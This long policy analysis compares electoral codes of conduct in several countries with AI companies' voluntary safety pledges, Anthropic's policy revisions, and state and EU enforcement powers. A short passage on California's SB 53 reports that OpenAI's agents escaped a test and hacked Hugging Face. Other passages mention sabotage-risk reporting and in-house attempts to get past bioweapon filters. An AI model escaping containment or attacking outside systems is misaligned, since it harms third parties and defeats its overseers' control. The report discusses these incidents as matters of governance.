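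The Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026) describes a faster method for the local elections of 4 November 2026. Under rules that took effect on 4 September, parties had to label AI-generated content and publicly correct false information within 36 hours of learning about it. Anyone could report suspected disinformation through a website. Because parties must make the corrections themselves, a false claim can be withdrawn during the campaign without a judge. But a party that refuses faces the same court process as before, so the deadline works best on parties already willing to meet it.

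### Nigeria's peace accords

Nigeria tried to restrain its candidates without courts. More than 800 people had died in violence after the 2011 presidential election. On 14 January 2015, the candidates for the next presidential election, including President Goodluck Jonathan and his main challenger, Muhammadu Buhari, signed the *Abuja Peace Accord on the Prevention of Violence* (2015). They agreed to speak out against violence by their own supporters as well as their opponents'. They also accepted monitoring by a National Peace Committee made up of statesmen, traditional leaders and religious leaders.

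Sharma (2022), in *Electoral Violence Mitigation Toolkit*, describes the committee as having moral authority but no means of making anyone comply. Abdulsalami Abubakar, a former military ruler, chaired it, and former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan and representatives of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council attended the signing. On 26 March, two days before the vote, Jonathan and Buhari renewed the accord and promised to accept the result, according to *2015 General Elections in Nigeria* (2019). Jonathan became the first sitting Nigerian president to lose an election, and he telephoned Buhari to concede before officials had announced the final result.

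Many people credit the accord with helping to keep the peace. The Better Evidence Project's *Preventing Armed Conflict In Nigeria* concludes that the committee prevented an armed conflict. Buhari told the committee in 2022 that the accord had "contributed largely" to the peaceful outcome, according to State House, the president's office. He had won the election, however, so he was not a neutral judge. Sharma's toolkit also credits the accord, but it isn't neutral either, because Sharma wrote it for the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that had helped to bring the parties into talks.

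There are other explanations for the concession. Jonathan lost by about 2.6 million votes, a margin much harder to dispute than a narrow one. He also faced a united opposition, the new All Progressives Congress, which *Violence Free Elections* (2019) describes as a formidable challenger to a party that had ruled for fifteen years. Whatever he had signed, he would have had to overcome that opposition to stay in office after losing. *Violence Free Elections* also notes that other peace campaigns had been under way since 2011.

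The 2015 result also matters, because the violence of 2011 began among Buhari's supporters after he lost. In 2015 he won, so they had no defeat to protest. Another loss for Buhari would have been the hardest test of the accord, and it didn't happen.

The accord probably still made conceding easier for Jonathan, who was already inclined to go. He had promised in public to accept the result, and breaking that promise would have embarrassed him in front of foreign governments and some of Nigeria's most respected figures. This raised R, the harm he would suffer from the public's reaction, even though the accord carried no formal penalty. There is little reason to think it would have removed a president who was determined to stay.

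The 2015 elections were not peaceful everywhere. The Rivers State Commission of Inquiry's *Commission of Inquiry to Investigate all the Politically Motivated Killings* (2015) covered killings and property damage in that oil-producing southern state before, during and after the vote. A promise by two presidential candidates may do little to restrain local politicians fighting over a governorship.

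Candidates signed similar accords for the 2019 and 2023 elections, but neither produced a concession like Jonathan's. The main losing candidates rejected the results and challenged them in court. Litigation is a peaceful way to dispute a result, so an accord that channels anger into it has still achieved something.

In 2020 the peace committee and Nigeria's election commission ran a joint accord for the first time, for the governorship elections in Edo and Ondo states. Three television channels broadcast the signings live. In a survey Sharma reports, 79 percent of respondents in Ondo believed violence would have marred the election if the committee had not intervened, but only 48 percent in Ondo knew it had intervened. Either the survey put the first question only to people who had heard of the committee, or many respondents were agreeing with the interviewer out of politeness.

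### Ghana's party codes

Specialists often cite Ghana's code as the model for a voluntary agreement. The parties in parliament write it themselves and revise it well before each election. National and regional bodies monitor it, and party leaders meet every month at the electoral commission to review compliance. Sharma notes that the code is not legally enforceable, but that other parties and the monitoring bodies can publicly rebuke a party that breaks it.

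Rival parties have good reason to report each other's breaches, as they do in India, but less reason to build a system that might later punish them too. A rival's rebuke is also easy to dismiss as campaigning, and a party that expects to need leniency later may prefer to say nothing.

In July 2024, five months before a national election, Ghana's parties signed another code, on election violence and vigilantism (the use of party-linked gangs). The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Ghana's general elections* reports that they also set up a commission under the National Peace Council, a public mediation body, to monitor the code. The parties had been signing general codes for years, so their need for a separate one on gangs suggests that the earlier promises had not got rid of the gangs.

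In Ghana, the governing party's candidate conceded the day after the December 2024 vote. The codes may deserve some credit, but the country had already changed governments peacefully three times since 2000. Politicians there have learned that a party that loses office can win it back, which gives them a reason to leave peacefully whether or not they have signed a code.

### Restraint by convention in Britain and Australia

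Before an election, British ministers stay in charge of their departments but postpone decisions that a new government might want to make differently. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, issues guidance for this period, commonly called "purdah", before each election. In 2017 the guidance applied for three weeks before the local elections of 4 May and for about seven weeks before the general election of 8 June. A minister who ignores it faces no set penalty, but ministers rely on civil servants to publish documents and run consultations, and those civil servants can cite the guidance if asked to act against it.

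That spring, the government tried to use the convention as an excuse to delay a draft air quality plan. The High Court had ordered ministers to publish the plan by Monday 24 April, after the environmental law group ClientEarth won a case over illegal levels of nitrogen dioxide. After business hours on Friday 21 April, the environment department asked for an extension to 30 June because of the elections. The judge saw the request on the day the plan was due. The government's lawyer told the court that publishing it would be "like dropping a controversial bomb", according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court rejects government bid to delay air quality plan* (2017).

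Mr Justice Garnham refused, ruling in the High Court of Justice's *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2017) that the guidance was convention, not law, and must ordinarily give way to a statutory duty or a court order. He accepted that a controversial plan might have a modest influence on the elections, but weighed this against the department's own estimate that nitrogen dioxide had an effect on mortality equivalent to 23,500 deaths a year. The guidance itself allowed consultations in exceptional circumstances, and he thought these qualified. He gave ministers until 9 May, after the local elections but a month before the general election. ClientEarth had not opposed a delay of that length.

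The convention still has some legal effect after the ruling. Garnham said courts would take it carefully into account, and he could imagine a breach leading to a claim for misconduct in public office. But the case shows a risk in any code meant to make powerful people do less. Nobody had accused these ministers of breaking the rules. They wanted to apply them more widely than necessary because the rules gave them a respectable reason to postpone bad news.

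Australia's caretaker conventions are similar. They begin when the House of Representatives is dissolved and last until the result is clear or a new government takes office. In 2025 they began on 28 March, five weeks before the vote. Governments are supposed to avoid major policy decisions, important appointments and large contracts. The prime minister's department advises on the conventions, but no outside body enforces them and no law sets a penalty for breaking them.

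Officials can still limit a breach by restricting the civil service's own publicity, but they can't stop a party from publicizing the same news. On election day in May 2022, Scott Morrison's government pressed officials to announce that the border force had intercepted a boat carrying asylum seekers. Officials published a short statement but declined to promote it. Morrison's party then texted voters about the boat.

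Both countries have long had parties that alternate in office, which encourages mutual restraint, and civil servants who expect to work for whoever wins. These two features may explain more of the conventions' success than any of the four conditions. A country without them could copy the guidance word for word and get much less from it.

### What cross-country research has found

Researchers have done very little statistical work on codes of conduct. Sharma writes that nobody has systematically evaluated their effectiveness, and cites a survey in which experts ranked voluntary codes last among ten ways of preventing electoral malpractice. The survey did not measure the codes' actual effects. A year later, the *Evidence Briefer Mitigating Electoral Violence* (2023) still called for rigorous cross-national studies.

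The closest study, *Electoral violence prevention* (Birch and Muchlinski, 2017), examined national elections from 2003 to 2015 in countries with more than a million people. The United Nations Development Programme assisted 99 of these elections, about 15 percent. In 26 of the 99, its work included attempts to change attitudes, such as codes of conduct, peace pledges, mediation or peace messages. In 46, it included training for groups such as election officials and police.

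The attempts to change attitudes were associated with less violence by governments and their allies. Elections with such programmes scored 0.86 points lower on a four-point scale of government intimidation. In a separate dataset of violent incidents, they had 0.66 fewer attacks by the state over ten months. The training was associated with 1.26 fewer attacks by other groups. There was weak evidence, in only one dataset, that the attempts to change attitudes increased violence by those groups.

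Birch and Muchlinski suggest that a public commitment morally binds a government to peaceful methods. If so, codes may work best on the actors with the most power. They call the effect of these commitments less consistent than the effect of training, even though it appeared in both datasets and the effect of training appeared in only one.

But the study cannot isolate the effect of codes, because it counts a signed pledge and a peace advertisement as the same kind of programme. It corrects for countries with weaker electoral authorities being more likely to get UN help, but not for whatever led some of those countries to get mediation and others training. A government that already intended to behave well might be more willing to host a signing ceremony. With only 26 elections in the group, a few such governments could produce much of the result.

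Birch and Muchlinski describe an experiment from Nigeria's 2007 election that avoids that problem. Collier and Vicente found that town meetings, street theatre and printed materials made voters less tolerant of violence and better able to resist intimidation. These campaigns were aimed at voters, so the results are not direct evidence about codes, but they suggest that campaigners can prepare the public in advance to react against a breach.

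### The four conditions compared

The table rates escalation by whether violators had reason to expect more than a rebuke, and timing by whether the duties and the response came early enough to matter. Publicity and independence mean what they did earlier. The ratings are judgments. Nobody can measure the neutrality of Nigeria's committee, so its "present" for independence is based on the committee's standing with both sides in 2015. South Africa gets "partial" for escalation because its courts have read the rules narrowly. Britain and Australia get "partial" for timing because officials can stop an improper act in advance, but governments remain free to act until the period begins.

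| Code | Escalation | Publicity | Timing | Independence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's Electoral Code | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Courts cleared the DA's message and the president's speech, and fined two men after the vote |
| Nigeria's peace accords | Absent | Present | Present | Present | The president conceded in 2015; losers went to court in 2019 and 2023 |
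| Ghana's party codes | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial | Power changed hands peacefully in 2024, as it had before the latest code |
| Britain's pre-election guidance | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Ministers tried to use it to delay a plan that a court had ordered |
| Australia's caretaker conventions | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Officials limited a breach in 2022 but could not stop the party's texts |

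## What AI companies have promised and which promises they have kept

AI companies and social media platforms have signed codes much like these, usually at the request of a government that had no law to apply. Their pledges about elections are the easiest to judge because those elections are over. The earliest of these pledges was modelled on India's Code.

### Pledges about elections

On 19 March 2019, during India's general election campaign, the Election Commission of India met representatives of the large social media platforms. According to its *Leap of Faith*, the Commission proposed that the platforms regulate themselves along the lines of the Model Code. The next day the platforms and their trade body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, presented a Voluntary Code of Ethics, which took effect immediately.

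The most specific promise in the social media platforms' voluntary code was to process complaints under section 126 of the 1951 Act within three hours, as Deccan Herald's *Social media platforms present voluntary code of ethics* (2019) reports. That section restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before the close of the poll, so the promise concerned conduct that was already illegal. The Hindu quotes a looser passage that committed the platforms to act only "where appropriate" and with freedom of expression in mind. DNA's *Social media to abide by poll code* (2019) adds that the code applied within existing Indian law. The chief election commissioner, Sunil Arora, welcomed the code as a good beginning but called it "a work in making", according to Country and Politics' *Social Media Platforms present "Voluntary Code of Ethics"* (2019).

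That September the association agreed to observe the code in all future elections. Election Commission of India's *"Voluntary Code of Ethics" by Social Media Platforms* (2019), which announced the agreement, states that Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Google, ShareChat and TikTok had observed the code in the general election. But the Commission had proposed the code, so it was not a neutral judge. A proper check would compare when each complaint was made with when the platform dealt with it. The code has at least lasted, since Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi's *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024) still lists it as applying to every general and state election.

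At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a larger group of technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. It had 20 signatories at first and later 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The signatories made eight pledges, such as checking their models for election risks, detecting and labelling deceptive content, and telling the public what they were doing. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggests that vague wording and the lack of binding requirements helped attract so many companies. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had seen too little concrete action.

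The fullest assessment is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. It used three sets of company statements. About 85 percent of the companies replied to a letter that Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's own questions in December.

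Companies may have taken Senator Warner more seriously than the Brennan Center because he could make trouble for them. Timing may also explain the difference, since Warner wrote before the American election and the Brennan Center wrote after it, when companies had less to gain from showing concern.

On average, the companies' responses addressed only about two-thirds of the pledges. Google gave details, including a contribution of 25 million euros to a fact-checking fund. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what they had done. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

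The Brennan Center graded companies on their own written claims, which it accepted as truthful and did not check against outside information (appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). The grades may be too high for companies that wrote good replies and too low for any that acted without reporting it. But transparency was one of the eight pledges, so a company that reported nothing broke at least that one.

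The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. The companies' reports are not enough to determine whether the accord helped or the danger that year was smaller than people feared.

### Promises made to governments

The broadest set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

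- test their models by trying to make them misbehave, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- research risks to society
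- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the scope of these promises changed. The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released. Read literally, it did not apply to a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own current best. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

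In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments had eight parts, covering risk management, accountability and transparency. Their core was the safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. If that count is complete, at least four of the Seoul signatories still had none.

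The promises at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi were much narrower. Companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers often neglect. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories, and notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit. India's technology minister also named Soket, another Indian company, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

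*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these had reached the official outcome. The pledge to publish usage statistics is at least easy to check, but neither pledge would stop a company from building or releasing anything.

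On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord is little more than two months old, so there is not yet much evidence of whether the companies have kept their commitments.

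### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues did the most systematic check of any of these promises. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks.

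They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

The average score was 53 percent. The table groups the companies by the date they signed.

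| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The Forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may have helped. But its members also have the most capable models and, in most cases, very large budgets, so membership itself may have made little difference.

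Results also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated by the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point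 for helping citizens understand the technology.

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 percent for model weights, instead of 23 percent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the results table gives it the full three points. The model weights commitment has the lowest average with either figure. Those three points also explain why Palantir's overall score is 37 percent in the text and 47 percent in the table.

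The main limitation of the scores is that they measure disclosure. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so gets zero, and it may have good reason for silence, since a detailed account of its security could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

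The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies because a federal database recorded emissions from both groups. Wang and colleagues had no such data and scored only companies that had signed. OpenAI might have taken most of the 25 actions it was credited with even if it had made no commitments to the White House.

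The study's evidence is now almost two years old. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more recent and draws on much better information, but it covers only one company. It examines part of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

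METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider using only public documents, as Wang and colleagues did, would have struggled to reach either conclusion.

### Broken promises

A company that doesn't carry out a promise as people expected may have broken it, reinterpreted it or openly revised it, though critics often call all three "broken". Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months. If it tests after four months, it has broken the promise. If it runs a quick partial test after three months and counts that as the test, it has reinterpreted the promise. If it announces before the deadline that it will now test every six months, it has openly revised the promise. The public gets less testing in all three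 cases, but the company tells people in advance only in the last one.

In 2024, Anthropic broke a voluntary commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required evaluations every three months, by finishing one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) discloses this in the policy's public history, along with other shortfalls from the same period. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. It responded by extending the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

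A later lapse was much more serious. Anthropic had promised to use classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these classifiers had been off for 11 months on exchanges with the company's contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded its verdict from February. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the general public, which probably reduced the danger, but 11 months is a long time to leave such a gap uncorrected.

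Both cases are public because Anthropic reported them. A company that publishes less about itself will seem to have broken fewer promises, so a list of known breaches is a poor way to rank companies.

### Reinterpreted promises

Vague promises are easy to reinterpret. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting, but they thought information sharing required more than telling everyone the same thing. Salesforce counted its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws towards the commitment on outside reporting. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because Salesforce had not specified whether the programme covered its AI systems.

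Neither company was necessarily acting in bad faith. The text did not define success, and both companies chose readings under which they had succeeded.

A conditional promise gives a company another kind of discretion, because somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability. A model would reach one of these levels, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

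On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier. That was a sensible response, but a company whose own staff decide when a burdensome duty begins has a reason to decide that it hasn't begun. METR later disagreed with Anthropic over a different threshold, which shows that informed outsiders may judge differently.

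### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February, two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Until then, as Williams and Freund note, it had publicly promised to have adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released any model that could cause a catastrophe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell too far behind, a commitment that version 3.0 dropped.

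The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, while security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold with a higher one and dropped its promise of the written case that had gone with it. In return, it promised a full report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it did not treat as hard commitments.

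Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. And some of the safeguards it would eventually need were more than any single company could put in place alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

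Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

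That argument is plausible, but the same competition existed when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. A pledge to pause matters mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is a good enough reason to withdraw the pledge, it never offered much protection.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

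Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, also reacted negatively at first. They feared that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its example as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They doubted that a risk report could replace a pause. A company that publishes a finding of unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway will attract less criticism than one that breaks a promise to stop.

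After considering Anthropic's options, Williams and Freund became more favourable to the company dropping its promise to pause and explaining why. They preferred this to keeping a commitment that the company would not honour. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when required, but Williams and Freund already thought that unlikely. It could also have kept the promise and used an escape clause. The first version of the policy allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", but the second allowed them whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

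The available evidence suggests that Anthropic revised the policy openly. The company published the new text and its reasons, and the policy had always allowed for updates. Nobody has shown that Anthropic reached a point where the old policy required a pause and carried on anyway. The critics still have a case, because Anthropic let people believe that the commitment to pause was firmer than the escape clause made it. Someone who took a job there because of that belief could reasonably feel misled.

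The timing also counts against Anthropic. It removed the AI R&D-4 threshold just after admitting that it could barely rule out having reached it. Similarly, in May 2025, it put its next security standard into effect the same month it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the change at the time. Anthropic had recorded the change in its public history rather than hiding it, but an amendment to a footnote is easy to miss.

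A promise is weaker if the company can revise it, even if the company never breaks it. In the earlier invented example, an actor would gain 10 from a breach but expect to lose 13.6, so it complies. Suppose it can also rewrite the rule first, losing 4 through bad press and reduced trust. It then has a net gain of 6 from rewriting the rule and doing what it wanted. The promise holds only if the actor would lose more than 10 whether it broke the promise or rewrote it.

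Anthropic can revise its own commitments at any time, whereas a chief minister in India can't rewrite Part VII of the Model Code of Conduct the week before an election. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in less than five months after version 3.0, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as the latest. Most of the changes it described were small, and some strengthened outside review, but outsiders must keep checking which promises are in force.

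### Promises kept, and restraint nobody had promised

Anthropic also kept some promises that took real work. Its policy required stronger safeguards before it released models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It spent many months developing classifiers to meet that standard and began using the safeguards in May 2025, at what it described as a reasonable cost. Given the later gap on contractors' conversations, Anthropic did not keep the promise in full, but the safeguards might not have existed so soon without it. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing its staff to build them.

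Anthropic has also kept to its new reporting schedule so far. The first risk report came out with version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August, within the six-month limit. On 6 October the company met a goal it had set itself for January 2027. It had promised to develop an internal method that could get past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company's automated system met that standard when compared with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had fixed the test in advance.

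In what looks like the most expensive act of restraint, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause covered only release, while the old promise had also covered training.

No promise required Anthropic to pause. It had dropped its commitment nine months earlier, and since April its policy had stated only that it remained free to pause. The decision is therefore evidence that a company can restrain itself to its own disadvantage, but not that a published commitment made it do so. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

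Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He points to another promise it has begun to carry out, to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a conditional promise to stop, like the one Anthropic removed in February, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot test.

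## Who could act against an AI company, and who would judge it

If Anthropic's leaders thought their models were safe and informed outsiders disagreed, the outsiders would have more ways to act than a year ago. California can now fine a large AI company that breaks its own published safety framework, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The table lists the steps available as of early December 2026, roughly from mildest to most severe.

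| Step | Who can take it | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone | Yes, often |
| Resignation | Employees | Yes; one helped to start talks in the Senate |
| Taking business elsewhere | Customers | Little sign of it over a broken commitment |
| Ending government contracts | US government | Yes, against Anthropic, for keeping a restriction |
| Deadline for hiring outside auditors | White House | Yes; it falls on 31 December 2026 |
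| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | California | No known fine |
| Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | New York | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
| Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of a model | European Commission | No known case |
| Legal order blocking a model | A US federal regulator | Exists only in bills |

### Criticism, resignations and contracts

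Public criticism takes few resources and sometimes works within days. On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the following Tuesday the company had promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Anthropic built its reputation on caution, so these critics can hurt it more than they could hurt a company that never claimed to be careful.

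Employees can do more damage by leaving, because few people could replace them. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a Semafor report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

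Few customers seem to have left an AI company because it broke a safety commitment. Most want help with code or writing, and a lapse in how a company guards its model weights does not change the product they receive.

A government can also stop buying a company's products. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court in response. The government was punishing the company for keeping a restriction, so a government can use its purchasing decisions to weaken a safety commitment as well as to enforce one.

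### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so these frameworks are no longer unenforceable codes in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. ARI (2025) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

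Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic in February from dropping its promise to pause.

The limits of SB 53 showed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials thought the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

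New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. But in the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A repeat of the Hugging Face hack might therefore not count in New York either.

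New York's attorney general has at least created a unit to lead enforcement of the act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). A separate state office will oversee the companies, but it named its first full-time employee only in September, according to Zhang (2026) in Yam News. Zhang reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

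These sums are small for the companies concerned. Both states count a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model.

The federal government has also opposed state rules, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. State laws may still shape what companies do in other states. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

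### Europe's larger fines

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that ignore it still have to obey the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are meeting those duties, and others have to find another way to show it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

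Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, order the model off the European market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This is the nearest AI equivalent to the arrangement in American nuclear power, where the operators' institute had mild powers that worked partly because a federal agency could shut a plant down.

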